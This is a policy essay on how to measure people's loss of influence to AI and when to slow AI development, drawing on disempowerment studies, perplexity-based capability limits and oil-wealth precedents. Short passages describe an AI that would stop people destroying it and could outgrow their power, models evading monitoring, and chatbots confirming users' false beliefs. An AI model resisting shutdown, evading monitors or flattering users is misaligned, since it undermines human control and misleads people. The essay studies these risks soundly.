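A government that wanted to slow AI down only when people were losing influence would need a pacing signal, a measured quantity that decision-makers use to decide when to slow, pause or resume the development or use of AI. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues listed indicators of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, but they gave values for very few and did not say how far each could fall before people were in trouble.

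### Pay, output and spending

The best-documented economic indicator is labour's share of GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60 percent for the United States in early 2025. The share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising rents. It can also hold steady while people lose control, because an officer who only signs off on software's decisions still draws a full salary, and large bonuses for a few AI engineers count as labour income.

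Tax records show how far a government depends on working people. Michael Mills (a different Mills from the Axios reporter) writes in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (2025) that personal income and payroll taxes provide 84 percent of American federal revenue. This figure is directly relevant to the argument that states look after the people who fund them. But Americans also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains, so the share might hardly change if AI made shareholders richer and workers poorer.

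Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. National accounts record wages and profits but don't separate out AI's work. Even if they did, AI's low prices would make its role look smaller than it is. If software assesses 1,000 planning applications at £1 each and an officer assesses 10 at £100 each, AI does half the work by value but 99 percent by number of decisions.

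Another proposed measure is the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. A statistician would first have to decide what counts as supervision. No one reviews a trading program's individual orders, but people limit what it can do, so counting all its trades as unsupervised would exaggerate the loss of control. If someone in a household taps "buy" on whatever an AI suggests, treating all those purchases as supervised would understate the loss of control.

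The last economic measure is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Companies would have to report this themselves, and they might exaggerate to impress investors or understate to avoid blame. Researchers who visit workplaces can get a more reliable picture, though of fewer firms. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT report from April on more than 20 companies. In the uses of AI that the report examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less running processes by hand, and the skills they needed showed no consistent change. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about supervision, but it doesn't show how often the supervisors overruled the machines.

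### Books, speeches and laws

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content people create, and how many people form close relationships with AI. Counting web pages would mislead, since software can publish millions of pages that nobody reads. Weighting pages by reading time would help, but most real cases mix human and AI work. Members of the British House of Commons, for example, appear to use AI to help write speeches. If an MP delivers a speech that AI drafted from three bullet points, a researcher has to decide whose speech it is, usually from the finished text alone. A measure of authorship would also miss selection, since software could choose which articles readers see on a news site even if people wrote all of them.

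The political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and the security services. Complexity is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because legislators wrote long and obscure laws well before AI, and AI could make a law shorter and clearer while deciding what went into it. The share of bills that AI helped to draft would be too crude, because a bill would count the same whether an official used AI to fix the punctuation or asked it for a housing policy and submitted the result. A better record would show who proposed each main provision and whether legislators changed it. Parliaments could keep such records, but legislators would have to disclose how much they delegate.

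Kulveit and colleagues also want to know whether democratic mechanisms still work. The V-Dem project already uses expert judgements to track how democratic each country is. But a free and fair election can still change little if every party feels forced to automate. A researcher could compare what winning parties promised about AI with what they did, but it would be hard to tell a loss of influence from ordinary broken promises.

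Kulveit and colleagues leave it to future research to work out how to distinguish AI that helps people do what they want from AI that replaces their influence. This is a problem for all these measures, because the same statistic can reflect either. If officials write twice as many policy papers with AI's help, they may have become more effective, or they may have stopped thinking about what the papers recommend.

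### "Who's in Charge?"

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring disempowerment directly. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic while writing this paper. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models classified the conversations and summarised common patterns.

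The study calls people disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In one example, a person who cares about a forest asks AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates her position and she submits it anyway, she has acted against her values even though she understood the situation correctly.

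A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They rated each conversation's potential for three kinds of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion includes cases where an AI confirms someone's belief in a government plot. Value judgement distortion occurs when people leave moral questions to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Action distortion occurs when they let the AI make personal decisions for them or write messages that they send word for word. The team also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

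Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe vulnerability, which was rated separately, appeared in about 1 in 300. Signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent. Some people regretted sending messages the AI had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These counts are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice don't go back and tell the chatbot.

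The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three scales, compared with about 5 percent on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 percent on software development. Many people can be affected even when the rates are low. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 percent is 76,000 conversations a day.

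Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The mix of people who left ratings may also have changed. As models improve, fewer people complain about simple mistakes, so troubling conversations could make up a larger share of ratings without becoming more common overall.

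Users were more likely than average to approve of conversations with moderate or severe potential. They were also more likely to approve when they had adopted a false belief, but less likely when they had acted against their values. If satisfied users can't tell that something has gone wrong, satisfaction surveys are a poor measure of influence.

The rates are rough estimates. The classifier's ratings were usually within one level of a human rater's, but that standard would still count a moderate case rated as severe as a match. Even a small error rate matters a great deal when severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two-thirds of the observed figure. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their results as precise.

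A larger limitation is that the study measured individual users, one conversation at a time. By its definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or live by their values, so someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has not been disempowered. That is sensible for one person, but a council whose officers have forgotten how to assess planning applications can no longer do without the software. Software development was the safest topic in the study, yet it may be where people do most to reduce the need for human work. A programmer could use Claude to automate a planning department and be rated "none" on every scale.

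Sharma and colleagues suggest one way effects on individuals could spread to society. Before AI works alone, people will compete using AI as an assistant. If the people who let it decide for them produce more, they will tend to win, and more of the economy's important work will reflect values that nobody holds. Testing this would mean following workers and their employers for years.

### Measuring power between groups

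In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose to measure power across a whole society. They start with four groups: the technology sector, government, academia, and civil society, which includes the general public. For each pair of groups, researchers would assess what resources one has, how it can use them on the other, which of the other's actions it can affect, how much more likely it can make those actions, and what compliance requires each side to give up. For example, a government can pass a law that changes what a technology company does, and a company can pay for university research that suits it.

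Each of the four groups has some power over each of the other three, which makes 12 such relationships. Each relationship has six aspects, so there are 72 entries. Kim and colleagues doubt that a single number could summarise them, because money and legal authority may not be comparable. They want experts from all four groups to settle the details through the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Anonymity should make it harder for powerful participants to dominate the others.

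Kim and colleagues have not yet calculated values for the index, but their initial judgement is that the technology sector is gaining power over the other three groups. They define power as a relation among people, so the index would be better at detecting power concentration than gradual disempowerment. If companies lost control of their AI systems, the index might show the technology sector as powerful because the companies would still own the data, money and chips.

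### The values inside an average

Politicians and journalists would probably want a single number anyway. Suppose researchers score people's influence from 0 to 1 and give the economy 0.6, politics 0.9 and culture 0.8. Then machines take over most work, and the economic score falls to 0.05 while the other two stay the same. The table shows three ways of combining the scores. A geometric mean multiplies the three and takes the cube root.

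| Method | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.77 | 0.58 | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0.76 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |

If the law required action below 0.5, the simple average would not trigger it, although people had lost nearly all their economic influence.

With a simple average, more influence in one area can make up for less in another. Someone who expects voters to protect people without jobs might accept that. With a geometric mean, halving a score lowers the total by the same proportion whether the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.1 to 0.05, and if any score reaches zero, so does the total. The geometric mean suits Kulveit and colleagues' view that people who lose economic influence will soon lose political influence too. If the total is simply the lowest score, no gain elsewhere can offset a loss in the weakest area. Weighting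 the areas equally is also a choice, and so is deciding what a score of 1 means. Setting 1 to the influence people had in 2025 implies that they had enough then.

Averaging across people raises the same problem. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, state these choices openly, in a formal measure of human power published in August. They measure a person's power by the range of goals that person could attain, whatever he or she actually wants. With the setting they prefer,

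power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

where each C is the probability of attaining one possible goal, with a discount for delay. The unit is the bit. Ignoring delay, a person who can certainly attain any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power. If each attempt had only a 50 percent chance of success, the squares would add up to 2 and the person would have 1 bit. Squaring the probabilities expresses a preference for a few reliable options over many unreliable ones.

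Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores with a formula that gives more weight to those with little power, and a parameter, ξ (xi), sets how much more. Suppose one person's power falls from 1 bit to zero. If ξ is 1, no gain to one other person who has 1 bit can make up for that loss, however large the gain, and if ξ is 10, the same is true of gains to as many as 1,023 such people. Under a simple average, a large enough gain to one person could always make up for another's loss. To choose ξ, a government that adopted the formula would have to decide how many people's gains could justify leaving one person powerless.

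Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as a goal for AI systems, and using it for a country would require a model of everything people might do and what would follow. It also counts people as powerful even if they can attain their goals only with AI's help, and discouraging that dependence would take an extra adjustment. In one of their simplified cases, an AI that tries to increase human power will usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. They also note that an AI might gain more power than the people it was helping. If that happened, the measure could keep rising while people gradually lost power relative to the AI.

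### From a measure to a trigger

Someone has to set the threshold for action, and nobody knows where the danger begins. A government that already collected most of its revenue from AI companies would have a reason to set it too low. This is a reason to agree on the threshold before anyone knows whom it will hurt, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for an intelligence explosion.

Mills proposes a trigger of this kind for job losses. It uses published American statistics:

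Job Disruption Index = (100 − E) + (U6 − U3) + 2 × (inflation − wage growth) × E/100

E is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. U3 is the standard unemployment rate, and U6 is a broader rate that also counts people who want full-time work but can find only part-time jobs. The last term rises when wages fail to keep up with prices.

With typical values, the index comes to 21.4, and Mills sets the normal level at 22. It would have peaked at about 35 after the 2008 financial crisis and come close to 30 during the pandemic. If it stayed above 37 for six straight months, companies would start paying a tax on their value, in shares or cash. The quarterly rate would be 0.01 percent for every point above 22, up to 0.49 percent. A fund would pass most of the money to adults and the government. The tax might end once the index fell to 33, and the gap between 37 and 33 would keep the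 tax from switching on and off repeatedly.

The proposal has a political advantage, because Congress could pass the tax while almost no one expected to pay it soon. But the tax could start too late if wages rise before they fall, as they do in Mills's own scenario of mass job loss. If the other figures stayed normal, the index would pass 37 when employment among people aged 25 to 54 fell from 80 to just under 65 percent. But if employment fell to 65 percent while the remaining workers' wages rose five points faster than prices, the index would be 35 + 3 − 6.5, or 31.5. The tax would not begin, even though almost a fifth of workers had lost their jobs. Dropping the wage term whenever it was negative would fix this.

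Any measure based on employment also reacts late. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, machines' share of work grows by about 11 percentage points every six months in the early 2030s, so a trigger that had to wait six months for confirmation would act on a figure about 11 points too low. The same wait would hardly matter in a forty-year transition, so employment measures work best in slow transitions, where the need for them is least urgent.

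People would also try to influence the numbers. Mills worries that politicians might interfere with labour statistics and suggests checking them against private data. Companies could hire people to approve whatever the software decides, which would satisfy a measure of human oversight without giving anyone control. Asking for more approvals could even make oversight worse. According to EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warned in an August position paper that people may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its actions.

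Tests of what people can do are harder to fake than counts of jobs or signatures. For example, a regulator could order a benefits agency to run one office without its software for a week and measure how many claims the staff handled correctly. The results would come years before mass unemployment, and the agency could improve its score only by keeping staff who knew the work.

The response has to match the kind of influence people have lost. Mills's tax would help people pay their bills, but at less than 2 percent of a company's value a year it would do little to slow automation or give workers back their leverage. A pause in AI development would do little about software already in use. If a regulator found that benefits officers could no longer do their jobs without their software, it would need to restrict that software's use or make the agency train people, whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic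 had paused development.

### Limits on the models themselves

OpenAI's leaders have proposed setting the pace by measuring AI instead of people. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

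Their suggested yardstick, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of writing. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about each token (a word or part of a word) as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, also called the loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he is using natural logarithms. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone.

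Developers can measure perplexity before anyone uses a model, so it gives earlier warning than wages or employment. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to counting computing power, because developers keep getting more from the same number of chips. Comparing different companies' models by perplexity is harder. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would seem closer to the limit than an equally good OpenAI model. Testing both on the same text and measuring the loss per character would remove the effect of token size.

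Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the practice stage that follows pre-training. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports that Kaplan compared two pairs of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

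Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade the limit by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

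Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among open-weight models that started with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 percent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A year's improvement would then take about 23 months, which is a substantial delay for someone who wants a slower transition, though companies that put more effort into reinforcement learning might get there sooner.

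Kaplan's extra measures would make the limits harder to evade, but they also concern models and the engineers who watch them. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, perplexity helps track what AI can do, and Pachocki's milestone covers only one part of society's capacity to control it. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as people become more capable, which would allow a wider test. Before developers passed a limit, governments could require evidence that courts and benefits agencies could still overrule their software and work without it. Otherwise, a council could hand its planning decisions to a model that had been on sale for years, even if every developer respected the limits.

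## Oil wealth in Norway, Alaska and elsewhere: can institutions be built before the money arrives?

A regulator can require a benefits agency to run without its software for a week only if a law gives it that power and someone with influence will defend the law. Institutions like this take years to build. A slow AI transition would allow that time, but people would have to finish building them while employers and governments still needed human workers. Oil is the nearest precedent because a government that sells oil can pay its bills without relying on its citizens' work, and several countries knew about their oil long before most of the money arrived.

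### How oil money loosens the tie between state and citizen

Economists call income a rent when it far exceeds the cost of earning it. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents that foreigners pay, and few of its citizens do the work that generates those rents. At times, oil has provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) drew several explanations of how oil wealth affects politics from earlier studies of oil-rich countries. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how it spends money. It can buy support with jobs and subsidies, prevent independent groups from forming, and spend more on police and soldiers. Another explanation is that a country whose growth comes from oil may never develop an educated, specialised workforce whose skills give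 it bargaining power. AI could take that bargaining power away from workers who already have it.

Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. The model used a country's oil exports as a share of GDP to predict its score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. It controlled for income, the country's previous score, the Muslim share of its population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil exports lowered the score by an estimated 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP.

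The effect depended heavily on how rich a country already was. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds a field that earns $10 billion a year. If its income per person is $800, the model predicts that its score will be 0.93 points lower after five years. At $8,000, the predicted loss is 0.16 points.

Food exports, which employ more people than oil exports of the same value, were associated with slightly more democracy. That fits the idea that governments pay attention to people whose work they need. The evidence on taxes is weaker. Allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, so low taxes may explain part of that effect. But the link between higher taxes and more democracy faded within two or three years.

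### Two centuries of data, or thirty years?

Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and any of them might explain why only one is a democracy. Researchers can reduce this problem with country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself at different times. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when the model included country fixed effects.

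In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this method on data from 1800 to 2006 and found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced an economically significant amount of oil before 1918, so the first century of data could show little about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then seized these companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without substantial oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic at more than twice the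 rate of those with it.

Andersen and Ross also objected that the 53 countries had no comparison group. Many of them had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further toward democracy.

Ross was defending his own earlier work, so independent support matters. Lall filled gaps in the data with a different method and sided with Andersen and Ross. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, where petroleum can form, because a country's politics can't change its geology, and found that oil impedes democracy while raising income per person. Haber and Menaldo were therefore right about most of the period they studied, but probably wrong about recent decades. Ross made a narrower claim in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) than he had in 2001. He concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments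 last longer, which doesn't imply that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

Oil did little measurable harm to democracy while foreign companies kept the profits, and much more once governments collected them, which suggests that it matters who receives the money. State ownership of AI companies could carry a similar risk, because public ownership of oil gave many rulers an income they didn't have to ask their citizens for.

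### Why larger windfalls need better institutions

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, asked in 2006 why resource wealth went with slow growth in Nigeria but not in Norway. In their model, entrepreneurs choose between running a business and grabbing resource money, for example through corruption. The letter λ (lambda) stands for how much of that money a business owner gets compared with a grabber. At 0 the grabbers take everything, and at 1 grabbing brings no advantage. All entrepreneurs will choose business if λ is at least

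λ* = R / (R + P)

where R is the resource money and P is the total profit from business when nobody grabs. If R and P are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If R is nine times P, it rises to 0.9. Institutions that cope with a modest windfall may therefore fail with a huge one, and advanced AI could produce a larger windfall than any oil field.

Mehlum and his co-authors tested the idea on the growth of 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They rated institutions from 0 to 1, using measures such as corruption and the rule of law. For a country rated 0.5, an extra ten percentage points of national income from resource exports was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth a year. The harm disappeared at a rating of about 0.93, which only 15 countries reached. A companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006), described a "double resource curse",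 in which resource wealth also makes weak institutions worse.

An economy can grow while its citizens lose influence, so studies of growth alone can't show whether they keep it. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) examines democracy directly. It compares each of 12 countries, after the peak of its oil discoveries, with a weighted mix of countries that had a similar past but no comparable oil shock. On average, democracy ended up 8 percent lower in the oil countries. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. This result covers only two countries, but it supports the view that a democracy copes better with oil if it is well established beforehand.

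### Norway had decades to make mistakes

Norway had a constitution from 1814, and all adults could vote by 1913. It also had experience of controlling valuable resources. When foreign investors began buying waterfalls for hydroelectric power, parliament passed emergency limits in 1906. In 1909 it decided that privately owned plants built under new licences would pass to the state after 60 to 80 years. When an American company found the huge Ekofisk oil field in the North Sea in 1969, Norway already had capable officials and voters who could remove a government that gave the oil away.

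Norway was less careful in the following years than its reputation suggests. In 1974 the government proposed extracting oil at a moderate pace to give society time to adapt, but later governments let production far exceed the level it had in mind. In the late 1970s Norway borrowed and spent in expectation of oil income. An expert committee proposed a savings fund in 1983, and the 1986 collapse in oil prices showed how risky it was to rely on that income. Parliament created the fund in 1990, but the government had no surplus to put in it until 1996, 27 years after the discovery. The slow start gave Norwegians time to overspend, see the damage and agree on something better while they could vote and the economy still depended on their work.

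Since 2001, a spending rule has separated Norway's budget from its yearly oil income. The state puts that income into a fund that invests abroad, and over time the government should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians first put that return at 4 percent and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017. If the fund holds 1,000 billion kroner and oil brings in another 200 billion, the government can spend about 30 billion that year instead of 200 billion, so ministers gain little from an oil boom.

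The rule allows more spending in a recession. It is a political agreement that a majority in parliament could abandon, but it has lasted because the main parties support it and expect voters to punish anyone who breaks it. By 2025 the fund held about 20 trillion kroner, or about 3.6 million per resident.

Norway's oil fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget. Most of the rest comes from taxes on the non-oil economy, so the state still needs its people to work. Norway has shown that a democracy can save a windfall, but it has never tested whether citizens keep their power when the state no longer needs their labour.

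### Alaska's dividend

Alaska learned from its mistakes faster than Norway did. Oil companies announced the Prudhoe Bay discovery in 1968, and the next year the state sold drilling rights for $900 million, several times its annual budget. The state had spent nearly all of the money before the pipeline opened in 1977, and many Alaskans thought politicians had wasted it. In 1976, before the largest revenues arrived, voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Legislators may spend what the fund earns but not the principal.

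Governor Jay Hammond proposed paying residents a dividend from the fund's earnings to give them a personal reason to defend the fund. The first version would have paid long-standing residents more, but the United States Supreme Court struck it down. In 1982 every eligible resident, including children, received $1,000. Under the formula legislators then adopted, officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21 percent of the total and divide half of that among the applicants. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years and 600,000 people applied, each would get $3,500.

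Hammond's strategy worked for more than thirty years. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But Alaska had abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and when oil revenue fell sharply after 2014, the state had few other sources of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The next year, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not bind legislators, who must approve the payment annually. The formula would have paid each Alaskan about $3,800 in 2025, but they received $1,000, which was less than a third of the first dividend after adjusting for inflation.

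Alaska could also have balanced its budget with an income tax, but that would have cost high earners the most. A smaller dividend takes the same amount from a surgeon as from a child in a poor family. While they still had jobs and votes, Alaskans lost most of the payment due under the formula, because the constitution protected the fund's principal but only an ordinary law protected the dividend. Plan A's citizens' dividend would need stronger protection, since far fewer of the people who relied on it would also have wages.

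### Kuwait had a fund first

Kuwait began saving its oil money long before Norway did. It set up an investment board in 1953, seven years after its first oil exports, and created a fund for future generations in 1976, the same year its emir suspended parliament.

Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family relied on merchants for money. In 1938 the merchants won an elected council, which the emir dissolved within months. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that the discovery of oil made the government less accountable to the merchants. Kuwait did not elect its first national parliament until 1963, after the ruling family had collected oil money for 17 years. Emirs suspended parliament again in 1986 and, for up to four years, in 2024.

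Kuwaiti citizens pay no personal income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. They are prosperous, but their political influence depends heavily on the emir's willingness to share power. This is close to relative disempowerment, and Kuwait's well-managed oil fund did not prevent it. About two-thirds of the population are foreigners, who do much of the country's work but cannot vote. Even necessary work brings people little influence if they can't organise or can be sent home.

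We can't tell from one case what Kuwait would have become without oil, and its neighbours without much oil haven't all become democracies. But the contrast with Norway, where voters already controlled the state that owns the fund, suggests that a savings fund protects people's money much better than their political power.

### Oil states still need people

An oil state can do without most of its citizens' taxes, but it still needs some citizens to pump the oil, run the ministries and carry weapons. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military. In late 1978, strikes by oil workers cut production by more than two-thirds at their height, and many soldiers later deserted or refused to fight protesters. The Shah lost power in early 1979. A ruler with automated oil fields and robot soldiers would not have depended on either group.

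Oil gave governments money for security, but they still needed people to provide it. In Ross's figures, countries with more oil spent more on their armed forces, but there was no sign that they had a larger share of their workforce in uniform.

Kuwait's rulers also needed their citizens again after Iraq invaded in 1990. The exiled ruling family promised to restore the constitution in return for citizens' support, and Kuwait held parliamentary elections in 1992.

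Oil also runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries and their own earlier trends. Income from AI would probably keep growing, so citizens who lost their influence could not expect to regain it by waiting for the money to run out.

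The comparison with oil understates the danger from AI in these respects, but it may overstate the danger in another. Oil rents come from a few places that a government can easily seize, whereas many companies might sell AI services, and their owners would want courts and stable laws. But those owners could be a small minority, and protecting their property wouldn't require giving everyone else a say. "The Intelligence Curse" makes a similar argument about states that stop gaining from their citizens' work.

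### What people could build in the time

Four safeguards could give people influence that doesn't come from their jobs: a public stake in AI wealth, AI delegates that represent individuals, faster democratic processes, and limits on what AI systems may own. Earlier reforms give a rough idea of how long each might take.

| Safeguard | Comparable reform | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | Norway, from finding the oil to the first deposit | 27 |
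| Dividend | Alaska, from the vote on the fund to the first payment | 6 |
| AI delegates | England and Wales, from the Law Commission's 1995 proposals on mental capacity to new powers of attorney | 12 |
| Faster democracy | Ireland, from the Citizens' Assembly's first meeting to the 2018 abortion referendum | 1.5 |
| Faster democracy | New Zealand, from the proposal for a new voting system to the first election under it | 10 |
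| Limits on ownership | Norway, from the first emergency limits on buying waterfalls to the 1909 law | 3 |

These examples all succeeded, and many similar proposals never became law, so the typical reform takes longer than the table suggests. Several of these reforms could be completed within a ten-year transition, but only if work began early. In *AI 2040*, machines take over most work within three years. In that scenario, a country that waited for widespread job losses before setting up even an Alaskan dividend would still be debating it when most people lost their leverage.

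Just under 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to unions, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Few workers in those jobs could organise a strike for any of the four safeguards, so they would depend mainly on their votes.

Public ownership and dividends would require national legislatures to create a fund or give people shares, and courts to protect whichever they chose. Both ideas have powerful supporters. According to Brookings, OpenAI has described a public wealth fund without endorsing a specific plan, and Anthropic has argued for capital accounts for every American. Brookings also found that Washington was mostly at an impasse over AI and jobs in June 2026.

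In Norway, Alaska and Kuwait, the money seems to have been easier to protect than people's control over it. A fund whose principal can't be spent without voters' approval would be safer than a payment that legislators set each year, and accounts in people's own names might be safer still. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could rewrite the constitution or tax the accounts. Public ownership would help most if it came early and gave citizens votes in AI companies as well as income. By itself, it probably wouldn't survive if citizens lost all their economic leverage.

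Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates, which might, for example, read a 900-page bill overnight and object to a clause that cuts their user's benefits. Developers would have to make the delegates loyal to their users, legislatures would have to define that loyalty in law, and public agencies would have to respond to the delegates. Powers of attorney are a useful comparison because they let one person act for another and make the agent legally answerable.

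AI delegates would help people argue their case, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to listen. A tenant's AI could argue perfectly and still lose because the landlord has plenty of other applicants. Delegates could do more where people keep a formal right, such as a vote or an appeal that officials must answer. They would also need protection from the companies that run them, because a company could change millions of them with a single update.

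Parliaments and election authorities could speed up democratic processes by letting citizens decide more often, or with better preparation. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 ordinary people heard evidence and recommended changes to the country's abortion law. Voters decided the question about a year and a half after the assembly first met. That is quick for a constitutional change, but in *AI 2040* machines' share of work grows by more than 30 percentage points over the same length of time.

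This safeguard could make all the others easier to build, so it should come early. But a vote changes nothing unless officials carry out the result. Kuwait's voters elected a parliament in April 2024, and the emir suspended it in May. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would necessarily serve people better, since it could leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural influences. If AI systems shaped what voters wanted, faster votes would only turn that influence into policy sooner.

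**Limits on what AI may own.** Legislatures would have to stop AI systems from holding property in their own right, and company registries would have to identify the people in charge of each firm. These limits are probably the easiest of the four to pass now, because no AI system owns a large fortune it could use to lobby against them. In 2024 Utah barred its government from recognising AI as a legal person. The law passed in one legislative session, though it leaves open how much a company's human owners may let AI decide.

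That gap matters because a person could own a company on paper while AI made all its decisions, which would make human oversight nominal. Countries would also have to cooperate, or firms could register wherever the rules were loosest. Governments may postpone safeguards they have already enacted, as the European Union did with its oversight rules for high-risk AI.

In 2007 a European court ruled that Norway's hydropower system unfairly favoured public owners. Norway rewrote the law and kept its hydropower mostly in public hands, a century after it first restricted who could buy waterfalls. It could do so because its politicians still answered to voters who wanted to keep the waterfalls public, and a limit needs that accountability if it is to last.
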